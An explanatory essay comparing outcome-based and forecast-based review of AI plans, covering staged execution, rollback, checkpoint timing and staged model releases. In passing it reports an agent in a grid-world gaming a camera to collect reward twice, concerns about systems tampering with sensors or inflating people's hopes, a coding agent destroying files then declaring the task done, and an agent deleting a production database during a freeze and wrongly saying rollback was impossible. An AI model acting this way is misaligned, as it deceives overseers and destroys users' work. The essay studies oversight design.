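# Judging AI plans by observed outcomes instead of predicted consequences

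## Judging a plan by forecast or by result

In outcome-based review, a supervisor lets all or part of an AI system's plan run, then judges the plan by its observed results. The alternative is forecast-based review, where the supervisor judges the plan by its predicted consequences before it runs. Forecast-based review is more familiar. Managers use it when they read a proposal before signing it, and programmers use it when they read AI-written code before running it. Outcome-based review attracts interest because AI systems may eventually write plans whose consequences no supervisor can predict.

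The planner is the AI system that proposes the plan. The reviewer is the person, committee or weaker AI system that decides whether the plan may start, continue or earn a reward. Each has a world model, meaning whatever it uses to predict the effects of an action. A person's world model is some mixture of theory, experience and guesswork.

A reviewer cannot always use the planner's own world model to judge a plan, because people may be unable to interpret it. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation working on AI-supported reasoning, gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules. One of MuZero's networks maps a state and an action to the next state, but training tunes it jointly with the others to maximise reward, so it need not contain anything a person could interpret.

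### When the planner predicts better than the reviewer

Forecast-based review becomes unreliable when the planner's world model is better than the reviewer's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) stated that future systems would learn models of their environment more complex than any human mental model, so the people instructing them would be unable to anticipate every consequence of the instructions.

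In the second game of its Go match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo baffled top players with move 37, which looked like a blunder. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method, that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous the move was. A reviewer who could veto each move would probably have blocked it, while one who waited for the end of the game would have rewarded it.

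Waiting for the result works better in Go than it usually does, though, because the rules define winning exactly. When a score only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy that scores highly may be a discovery or a bad strategy that the score fails to penalise. Farquhar and colleagues think we cannot assume that humans will tell the two apart.

One response is to strengthen the reviewer through scalable oversight, a field whose methods include having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Kenton and colleagues (2024) that weak language models could judge stronger ones in some regimes, but failed once the capability gap grew too large. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks it would be hard to enable average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. According to *Comprehension Audits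 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Outcome-based review changes what the reviewer has to judge, without making the reviewer more capable.

### An invented example

Suppose a city adds a chemical to its drinking water to slow corrosion in its pipes, some of which contain lead. An AI planner proposes a cheaper treatment. The city's water board reviews the proposal, but its members do not know enough chemistry to check the planner's prediction that the pipes will hold.

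If the board approves, the chemical bill falls within a day, but if the prediction is wrong, the pipes corrode over months and lead enters the water. Children who drink it absorb lead, and changing the treatment later cannot undo that. The board learns about lead from tap water samples taken at a limited number of homes that somebody selects.

In forecast-based review, the board studies the planner's report, perhaps hires a chemist, and votes before the new treatment starts. In outcome-based review, the board lets the treatment start, perhaps in one district, and then checks the bill, the pipes and the samples.

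### Three distinctions that get mixed up

Judging a plan by forecast and judging it by result differ most plainly in timing. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for software that carries out language models' actions. It separates "pre-facto" validation, in which a person checks an action before it executes, from "post-facto" validation, in which the person checks what the action produced. When a plan is half finished, a reviewer uses the results so far to decide about the rest, and that decision still involves a forecast.

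A reviewer can examine a plan's results or the process behind them, and can do either before or after the plan runs. Ought describes process supervision as judging whether each piece of work is structurally the right thing to do. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the modules and the deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

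| | Before the plan runs | After some or all of it has run |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The board weighs a prediction of lead levels | The board reads the lead levels in tap samples |
| Process | The board checks whether the planner tested the treatment on the city's kinds of pipe | The board checks whether operators dosed the water as planned |

Forecast-based and outcome-based review, as defined here, both concern results, either predicted or observed. The literature often doesn't separate this difference in timing from the difference between reviewing results and reviewing process. Patil and colleagues contrast post-facto validation with overseeing "the process or the intermediate outputs", so their contrast involves both when the review happens and what is reviewed. In the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer scores each action by how useful it seems for the future.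 That score is a forecast of results, yet an update to the essay *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* lists the method's name as a synonym for process-based supervision.

In machine learning, "outcome" can also have a narrower meaning, a model's final answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared rewarding a model's reasoning steps with rewarding its final answers to mathematics problems. Rewarding the steps worked better, even when judged by final answers. But a final answer has no consequences until somebody uses it, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a water board should trust forecasts or tap samples.

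The remaining distinction is between a good decision and a good outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate decisions such as a physician's choice to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the man recovers and in another he dies. The odds were the same in both versions, so the decision was equally good. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, applies the point to AI systems that sort insurance claims. A system may mishandle a claim that then settles without trouble, or sensibly handle one that becomes expensive for reasons nobody could have anticipated.

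Although this seems to count against judging plans by results, Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome may properly change a judge's view of a decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge did not. A judge who doesn't know what odds the physician had in mind may reasonably take a death as some sign that they were poor. They add that outcomes are most useful when the judge has little other information, especially when decision makers have a motive to deceive about what they knew. A weak reviewer judging a strong planner is in roughly that position. Outcomes can also correct beliefs about the odds across a run of similar decisions, as drawing cards gives information about a deck whose contents are unknown. In both cases, the result is fallible evidence about the plan.

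### Staged execution and hindsight feedback

In staged execution, a plan stops at a checkpoint until a reviewer has looked at the results so far and decided whether to continue, change or end it. The water board, for example, would treat one district and meet again after some months. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes a division of labour that suits this approach, in which some AI systems generate plans, others criticise them, others carry out small steps, and independent monitoring guides revision. One reason for staging is practical. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, notes that a person cannot review every action in advance if the agent is supposed to run unattended for a long time.

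Hindsight feedback is used to change how an AI system plans, not to stop a particular plan. In much of today's training, people score a system's output before its results are known (foresight feedback). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value behind such a score as the benefit a person expects, given their beliefs after the interaction. The system's own output helped form those beliefs, so training can reward it for making people too hopeful. The paper proposes showing evaluators the real or simulated results before collecting their scores. Farquhar and colleagues cite this work but take the opposite position. They want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and never on its observed consequences, because rewarding consequences can teach a system multi-step strategies for getting high scores in ways nobody wanted. They accept that a system trained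 their way would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up to their work, describes the same tension in automated science. An overseer who rewards experiments for statistically significant results brings back the pressure that produces false discoveries, but rewarding only compliance with a pre-registered protocol may restrict the system too much for it to discover anything.

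### The argument in five premises

The case for outcome-based review, in either form, comes down to this:

1. Reviewers judge results better than they judge forecasts.
2. Results arrive in time for the reviewer to act on them.
3. Somebody can undo bad results, or put a bound on the harm.
4. The reviewer can credit the results to the plan.
5. What the reviewer sees is what happened.

If all five premises hold, a reviewer can supervise a planner without being able to check its predictions. The premises depend on one another. Late results matter less if nothing lasting happens in the meantime, and a permanent effect matters less if it is small. The water plan gives reason to doubt each premise.

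Patil and colleagues directly support the comparison in premise 1. They argue that in many cases checking an action after seeing its output is much easier than checking it beforehand, since code is hard to understand by reading it. They offer this as a reason to design software in a certain way, not as a measurement of how well reviewers do. On some tasks, though, seeing the result may not help much. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for evaluation and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. In the invented city, any board member can read the chemical bill, but it is harder to judge whether a slight rise in lead at a few taps is noise or the start of a problem, and doing so may take some of the knowledge of chemistry that the board lacked.

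Timing (premise 2) is also a problem, because the bill arrives in a day and the corrosion takes months. Ought observes that gathering outcome data for long-range forecasting, policy and institutional planning ranges from expensive to impossible. Patil and colleagues add that a system waiting for feedback may build further work on top of an error. A board under pressure to decide will be tempted to use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later, more important result. The bill could serve as one, but it would look just as good if the pipes were corroding.

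Premise 3 leaves two ways out, and Patil and colleagues provide for both. Their software undoes an action where possible. Where it can't, as with an email sent some time ago, it limits what the system can access. A user might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the system access to their bank. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that rolling back may be impossible when agents take consequential and irreversible actions. This would not matter in the situation the essay *Low-stakes alignment* describes, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. The board can restore the old chemical in an afternoon, but the absorbed lead is an irreversible effect, meaning one that no later action can undo at acceptable cost. Treating a single district first limits how many children the plan exposes but does not protect the children in that district.

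Suppose lead levels do rise over those months. The city may also have switched to a different river, or disturbed old pipes while digging up a street. To attribute the rise to the treatment (premise 4), the board needs to estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened without the plan, which nobody can observe directly. Patil and colleagues note a related difficulty in software, where success or failure often shows only in aggregate and does little to identify the action that caused it. Steady lead levels would be ambiguous too, because a reckless plan can turn out well by luck.

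As for premise 5, the board sees only water samples from the homes that somebody picked. If those homes have newer plumbing, the figures will be low whatever the water is like elsewhere, even if nobody intended it. The risk grows if the planner helps choose the homes and is rewarded based on the figures. Measurement tampering means making measurements show a good result that did not occur. Ought expects sufficiently capable systems to do this, by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, whenever it is the easier way to a high score. Farquhar and colleagues produced a toy version in a simulated grid. Their agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and the task ended once a camera detected a block going in. An agent with ordinary long-horizon training learned to put a block in front of the camera and collect the reward twice.

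## Whether reviewers judge results better than they judge plans

To judge the water treatment before it starts, the board has to list the ways it could turn out, decide how good or bad each would be, and estimate how likely each is. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and values v₁, v₂ and so on, the plan's expected value is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The vote can depend on probabilities that the board cannot estimate. Suppose there are only two possible results. If the pipes hold, the city is better off by 1 unit because the chemical is cheaper, and if they corrode, it is worse off by 50. With a probability p of corrosion, the expected value is (1 − p) − 50p, so the plan is worth starting only if p is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. People who know little chemistry can't tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, yet the two call for opposite votes. Once the pipes have corroded, the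 board can judge the result without knowing p, as long as it notices the corrosion and knows that it is bad.

The main argument for premise 1 is that recognising a result takes less knowledge than predicting it. But the board sees tap samples, not the pipes, so it still needs a probability for each result given the samples. If the samples show clearly what happened, one of those probabilities is close to 1 and the sum is roughly the value of that result. Otherwise, the board still has to weigh several possibilities, though perhaps fewer than before.

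A board that judges by observation also has to decide which results matter and know where to look for them. If it has never thought about lead, it will look at the chemical bill and be satisfied. It would notice brown water unprompted, but lead in water has no colour. Spotify gives an example from its product experiments of a 0.2% decrease in a metric that nobody was watching. Such losses add up over many changes, so the company requires checks for them.

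### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes closest to testing the premise directly. The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, had researchers carry out ideas that other experts had already scored on paper. In an earlier study, the same three authors had collected ideas from human experts and from a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who saw only the written proposals scored the AI ideas higher.

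For the new study, 43 researchers named their preferred topics, and each received a random idea from those topics without learning whether a person or an AI system had written it. AI systems had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and producing a four-page paper. They could change experimental details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

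| Mean score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Effectiveness is the most useful measure here because reviewers had to guess before execution whether a method would work well, and afterwards they could read the experimental results. Their guesses were about right on average for human ideas but nearly two points too high for AI ideas. The scores of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on all four measures.

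Reviewers' forecasts for human ideas were right on average but were almost no help in picking out which ideas would work. Si and colleagues correlated ideas' scores before and after execution, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.02 among human ideas and 0.17 among AI ideas. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, meaning that ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. These figures are rough. With 24 ideas, a standard 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and any disagreement between individual reviewers pushes the correlation towards zero.

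The reviewers' written comments help explain the drop. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and scored it on that basis. One remarked that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects looked at measured performance and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing requirements and poor generalisation, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

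Some of the flaws were already present in the written ideas. The researcher assigned to one AI idea found that it called for a dataset that does not exist. Six AI ideas included evaluation by human raters, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic scoring. For one of these, the plan to use native speakers as raters had been a major reason for the high excitement scores. Leaving out all six didn't change the conclusions. But a more careful reviewer could have caught some problems before seeing results, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of seeing results from the benefit of having more to look at.

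The fall in novelty scores is odd, because whether an idea is new does not depend on whether it works. Perhaps reviewers understood the AI methods better once somebody had built them. Or perhaps poor results lowered their opinion of everything else, which would be the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. In that case, the later scores are partly wrong too.

After execution, human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on every measure, but the difference was not significant when each idea counted once. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes it significant on most measures, but this overstates the evidence because several reviews concern the same project. It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that the human ideas were better. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A newer model might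 write proposals whose scores fall less after execution, or ones that mislead reviewers more, especially if its training rewarded it for impressing them.

Finding out was expensive. The researchers put in roughly 4,400 hours to produce the results, compared with about 160 hours for reviewing them.

### How often proposed improvements work

Software companies get results much more easily. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one, then compares how the two groups behave. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published estimates of the share of tested ideas that improve what the company wants to improve: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% at Airbnb's search service. Spotify's *What is a Win Rate?* gives about 12%. Companies count success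 differently, so these figures are rough.

The people proposing the changes know their product well and, as Dmitriev (2016) pointed out in a talk about Microsoft's experiments, they build features because they believe the features are useful. But a low success rate doesn't prove that they forecast badly. A team that tests ten long shots and expects one to work has forecast well if one does. Long shots make sense when tests are cheap, and a product has few easy gains left after years of tuning. Bing (2013) reported that less than a third of ideas moved the metrics they were meant to improve, and that the share was even lower in an "optimized domain" like its own.

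In the Microsoft experiments that Dmitriev summarised, about a third of ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did significant harm. The harmful results are harder to dismiss, because presumably nobody builds a feature expecting it to make things worse. The tests showed that those teams had got even the direction of the effect wrong.

Spotify says its tests are mainly for catching such mistakes. *Beyond Winning* counts an experiment as successful if it yields enough valid information to inform a decision, whether or not the change was an improvement. About 64% of Spotify's experiments meet that standard. That is far above the win rate, but more than a third still don't inform a decision, even though Spotify has its own experimentation platform. The water board has no such platform and only one city to test in.

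### What people learn from seeing outcomes

Results might also help the board judge the planner's next proposal, by showing how far to trust the planner. Studies of people making decisions with AI advice have seldom examined this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 124 such studies by Lai and colleagues (2023), in which only 6 offered participants outcome feedback, such as the correct answer after each case.

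Berger and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that 10 included outcome feedback. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback. For each experiment, they compared how well people did with AI help to how well the person or the AI system did alone, whichever was better. They measured the difference in standard deviations, so a positive number means that people with AI help did better than either alone.

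| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies where the AI system explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Explanations of AI advice were associated with worse results when people never learned the right answers, and with better results when they did. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to check whether the AI system is reliable. That seems plausible, because an explanation can be persuasive even when the advice is bad.

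However, this evidence is weak. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so those that gave it may differ from the rest in other ways, and the uncertainty around both positive figures includes zero. Berger and colleagues also note that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. In three studies with data on each decision, they found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI system only when they had informative signals. Someone who gets thirty prompt, correct answers can learn much more than a board that gets one ambiguous set of lead readings after several months.

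### When the result is as hard to read as the plan

Patil and colleagues argued that it is easier to check what code does than to read it. But if the plan is for an AI system to write a large program, the result is also code, and a reviewer who reads it to decide whether it is sound is predicting how it will behave. A reviewer who runs the program learns whether it handles the cases somebody thought to try, but not whether it has a security hole that nobody has attacked yet. In terms of the sum above, several results with very different values are still possible after the review.

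The effects of changing a market can be just as hard to judge. Suppose a site that lets out holiday homes tries a new design on half of its customers, and they book more homes, leaving fewer for the other half. Comparing the two groups would make the design look good even if it had only moved bookings from one group to the other. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) gives an example of this kind of problem where the chance of a false positive from the usual test approaches 1 as the experiment grows, so collecting more data would not correct the error.

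Reviewers can misjudge even a plain count. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of two web pages in which 3 of 82 visitors to the old page did what the site wanted, compared with 12 of 75 on the new page, an apparent improvement of 337%. This was a clear success by the usual statistical standard, but they don't believe it, because they had never seen a gain near that size in tens of thousands of tests at several companies. They calculate that the site would have needed about 41,600 visitors per page to reliably detect even a 10% improvement.

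Their argument shows why interpreting results still requires forecasts. Say a company tests 1,000 ideas and 80 of them really work, the same rate as at Airbnb search. A well-designed test detects about 64 of the 80. At the usual significance threshold, about 23 of the 920 useless ideas also pass by chance. So 23 of the 87 apparent successes, or 26%, are false. If a third of the ideas had worked, as at Microsoft, 6% of the apparent successes would be false. Readers of a positive result therefore need some idea of how likely the idea was to work before it was tested. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve common ways to misinterpret the metrics from such experiments, and warns that having good metrics "is not enough".

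These problems weaken premise 1 more in some cases than in others. The web company still gains a lot by testing, because a rough success rate for past ideas is much easier to get than a forecast for one particular plan. The reviewer of the large program may gain little until something goes wrong.

### When forecasts improve

Seeing the results helps reviewers less if the results can be predicted from the plan. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas whose results were known, and combined it with a tool that searched earlier papers. The system then predicted which idea in a new pair would do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right for 77% of 1,585 pairs, while leading models without this training did about as well as guessing.

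Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to human experts, with five experts judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, no better than chance, which fits the weak correlations in the execution study. The system was right on 29, but a lead of seven pairs is only modest evidence that it beats experts. On a set of unpublished ideas, which the system could not have seen in training, its accuracy was 63.6%.

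More recent work shows that the improvement comes from access to earlier results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how much a given change, such as a different training schedule, would improve an AI system. They scored how closely the predicted ranking of the changes matched the real one, again on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 with only a description of the set-up, and 0.77 when it could also read the records of earlier experiments in the same set-up.

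In one set-up, the weakest of the 13 models tested did better with records than the strongest did without them. Longer reasoning helped much less than records did. Records from other set-ups also helped, but less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

Those records came from 2,653 real experiments that used about 172,000 hours of processor time, so the good forecasts depended on a great many observed results. Old results can also mislead in a new setting. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of a training algorithm called Muon would help, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, but the variant did harm in a set-up that already used Muon.

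This sort of forecasting works best when people can run many similar experiments and score each with a single number, which is also when outcome-based review is easiest. For a one-off plan like the city's, there may be few records to learn from. A reviewer who relies on an AI forecaster also has to decide whether to trust it. If its reasoning is too hard to follow, the obvious check is to compare its past forecasts with what happened.

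Outside AI research, the forecasts are much worse. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their successors may do better.

The experts were clearly better than the models at knowing when they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' own ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy, but the models did better on the questions that the experts had rated feasible. This suggests that experts could decide which plans a reviewer can judge by forecast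 and which need a trial, though the water board would still have to hire a chemist to make that decision.

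## Carrying out a plan in stages with checkpoints

In staged execution, a reviewer sees some of a plan's results before most of the plan has happened. For the invented water board, it would go like this:

1. The board divides the plan so that each stage produces results it can inspect. The first stage treats one district.
2. It limits what the stage can affect. Operators add the new chemical only to that district's supply and keep the old one in stock.
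3. Before anything starts, it writes down what it will measure and which values will stop the plan. It might sample 50 homes and stop if more than three exceed a set level of lead.
4. Operators run the stage.
5. At the checkpoint, the board compares the measurements with the limits.
6. It then moves on to the next district, revises the plan or rolls back to the old chemical.

A careless choice in step 3 lets a failed stage pass. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed each file it tried to move. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this part of the job finished. The old folder would have been empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed, so the agent should have checked the new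 one.

### Undoing a stage or confining it

Post-facto validation, Patil and colleagues' proposal to check actions after they run, depends on step 6 being possible. Their software, GoEx, can have a language model write an undo action for each action. Sending Slack messages can be reversed by deleting them, but the software also needs the number of messages to delete. GoEx records whether each undo worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. Developers who want a guarantee can supply their own list of actions and undo actions.

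For databases, GoEx can make a change at once and run the model's undo action if the user objects. This lets other people keep working, but it relies on the model having written a correct undo action. GoEx can instead hold the change open until the user accepts it, which is slower but uses the database's own guarantees.

Saving the state of a system after every action takes a lot of computing resources, so Patil and colleagues group actions together and save the state between groups. The user commits a group to make its changes permanent. Users can also require all-or-nothing execution, where a failure at any step returns the system to its state before the first step. This matters when a partly finished task is worse than one never started, such as a transfer that has taken money from one account without adding it to another.

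When an action can't be undone, GoEx falls back on damage confinement, which limits the agent's access. The method is crude. The software looks for the name of a service in the user's request and gives the agent credentials for that service only. Patil and colleagues also accept that checking afterwards is not always better. They would rather judge a cake by tasting it than by reading its recipe, but for an audit report they might prefer to check the process.

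According to Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an action can be undone exactly only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes it has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Of the 203 tools that their draft registry places outside the safest class, 115 are in the least reversible one. These labels are rough. Sufi's own AI-assisted review of 148 tools matched the registry for only 75, and most of the differences put a tool in a less reversible class.

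Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the old text but erased edits that somebody else had made since. Merging the saved copy with the current file removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if the two were in separate paragraphs, but this method did not try to resolve overlapping edits. Deleting a table that an agent had created made a database look just as it had before, even if this destroyed a row that another user had added. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that work at the same time, since undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with all the others. A second advantage of a checkpoint soon after an action is therefore that fewer people will have built on the result.

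According to *POLAR* (2026), a more recent system, SagaLLM, prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the workflow fails. Another recent system, STRATUS, saves a checkpoint for each group of actions, then keeps or reverts the group depending on a single measure of severity. This automates outcome-based review, but the review can be no better than the measure it uses.

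*Cordon* (2026) instead holds back all of a task's effects and releases them together after validation. This avoids much of the need for undo, but gives the reviewer fewer outcomes to observe. If an email is held back, for example, the reviewer still has to predict how the recipient will react. Reviewers therefore rely more on prediction as a system holds back more effects.

Whichever method a system uses, the agent that made the mistake should not be in charge of recovery. Vanlightly recounts how an agent made by Replit deleted a user's production database during a freeze on changes, then told him that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and got his data back. Many systems don't give users that option. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

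### When rolling back repeats the mistake

Even a perfect rollback helps only if something different happens next. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound checkpoint can still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and trace each failure to its earliest fault. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have gone wrong again. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but never fully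 removed the error. They typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error.

These figures depend on a model's judgement of what would have helped, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents or measure agreement with human annotators. But the difficulty is plausible, and it suggests that an agent should keep some information from a failed attempt when it returns to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. For the water board, going back to the old chemical protects the district, but the planner also needs a record of which pipes corroded so that it can use it when proposing another treatment.

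### Where checkpoints belong

A reviewer cannot stop an agent after every step, so it helps to know which steps matter most. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied agents doing simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They separated steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from steps that only gather information. For each type, they counted how many more or fewer steps an agent took than a successful run did, and estimated how much each extra or missing step lowered the odds of success.

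| Fall in the odds of success per deviation | Airline, state-changing | Airline, information only | Shop, state-changing | Shop, information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

This seems a strong reason to put checkpoints at state-changing steps, which made up only 14% to 18% of the total, but the result is partly built into the test. τ-Bench scores success largely by the final state of a database, so an unwanted change to the database is close to a failure by definition. The figures are also correlations. An agent that has misunderstood the customer may take wrong steps of both types, with only the state-changing ones affecting the score.

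Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard requires the user to confirm each state-changing step, which interrupts about one turn in six. It raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on the shop tasks by about 11%. A language model simulated the user, and the safeguard also reminded the agent of its instructions and tidied its context, so the effect of confirmation alone is unclear. The user still has to predict what an action will do before confirming it, but this is a modest prediction because it covers a single action, such as a refund, and the user knows all the earlier results.

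A plan carried out in stages can require few checkpoints. In one run that Wang and colleagues discuss, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. A person asked to confirm those two actions could have caught the problem.

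Checking only state-changing steps would leave many errors in place for a long time. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors typically first appeared about a fifth of the way through, mostly as bad decisions or invented facts. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. A reviewer at a checkpoint should therefore check the facts the plan relies on as well as the changes it has made. Because the study covered only failures, it doesn't show how often such a reviewer would raise false alarms in runs that were going well.

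### How long to wait between checkpoints

For a plan that runs continuously, the reviewer also has to choose how often to check it. Less frequent checks take less of the reviewer's time but give faults longer to do damage. The following calculation is the author's own, not a published result.

Suppose an AI system orders stock for a chain of shops. Each review costs c, faults begin at random at an average rate of f per day, and each fault wastes d per day until a review finds it. If reviews are T days apart, they cost c/T per day. A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two reviews, so on average it lasts T/2 days and wastes d·T/2. With f faults per day, the total is

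cost per day = c/T + f·d·T/2

The slope of this cost is −c/T² + f·d/2. Setting it to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(f·d))

If a review costs $2,000, faults occur at a rate of 0.01 per day and a fault wastes $10,000 per day, the best interval between reviews is 6.3 days, with a total cost of about $632 per day. The total would be $2,050 per day with daily reviews and about $1,570 with monthly ones. The interval doesn't need to be precise, because halving or doubling it raises the total cost by only 25%. Nobody is likely to know the fault rate of a new AI system very well, but overestimating it by a factor of four would only halve the interval.

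The formula assumes that each review finds every fault, that fixing a fault costs nothing, and that faults do steady damage without making each other worse. If each review instead has an independent 50% chance of finding a fault, the best interval falls to about 3.7 days and the cost rises to about $1,095 per day. More frequent reviews do not help if the reviewer misses the same type of fault every time. They also do not help with the delay before a fault has any visible effect, or with harm that cannot be repaired.

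The best interval between reviews also depends on the size of the stage. If the system starts with a twentieth of the shops, a fault wastes $500 per day instead of $10,000, and the best interval grows to 28 days. So if the fault rate stays the same, reviews should become more frequent as the plan expands. People tend to review less often instead, because they relax after a few good results. That is right only if those results show that faults have become rare enough to offset the greater damage each one can do.

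### Releasing an AI model in stages

An AI company can release a model in stages, first to selected testers, then to some customers, then to everyone. The early stages limit how many people are exposed to the model, and the company needs to decide beforehand which problems would stop it from moving to the next stage.

A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a serious fault affects one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of producing a single case, and it takes about 30,000 users to raise that chance to 95%. If the company released the model to a million people, about 100 would run into the fault. A larger trial doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because selected testers may use the model differently from the public, particularly from people who want to misuse it.

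How far the company can roll back depends on how it releases the model. It can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back answers people have already received. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot get them back.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Each added checkpoint raises the chance of mistaking random variation for a real effect. Suppose the new water treatment makes no difference to lead levels, and the board runs a standard statistical test at each of five checkpoints. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which testing after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 observations raised the chance of at least one false alarm to 14.3%. Five tests on separate data would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The simulated figure is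 lower because each test reuses the data from earlier ones. The chance also depends on the timing of the tests. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five tests between 10 and 200 observations gave 16.5%.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a medical trial of a treatment with no effect. When each group had 143 patients, 29 had done well in one group and 45 in the other, a statistically significant difference. With 142 patients in each group, the difference had not been significant. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger, so the difference was well within what chance would produce.

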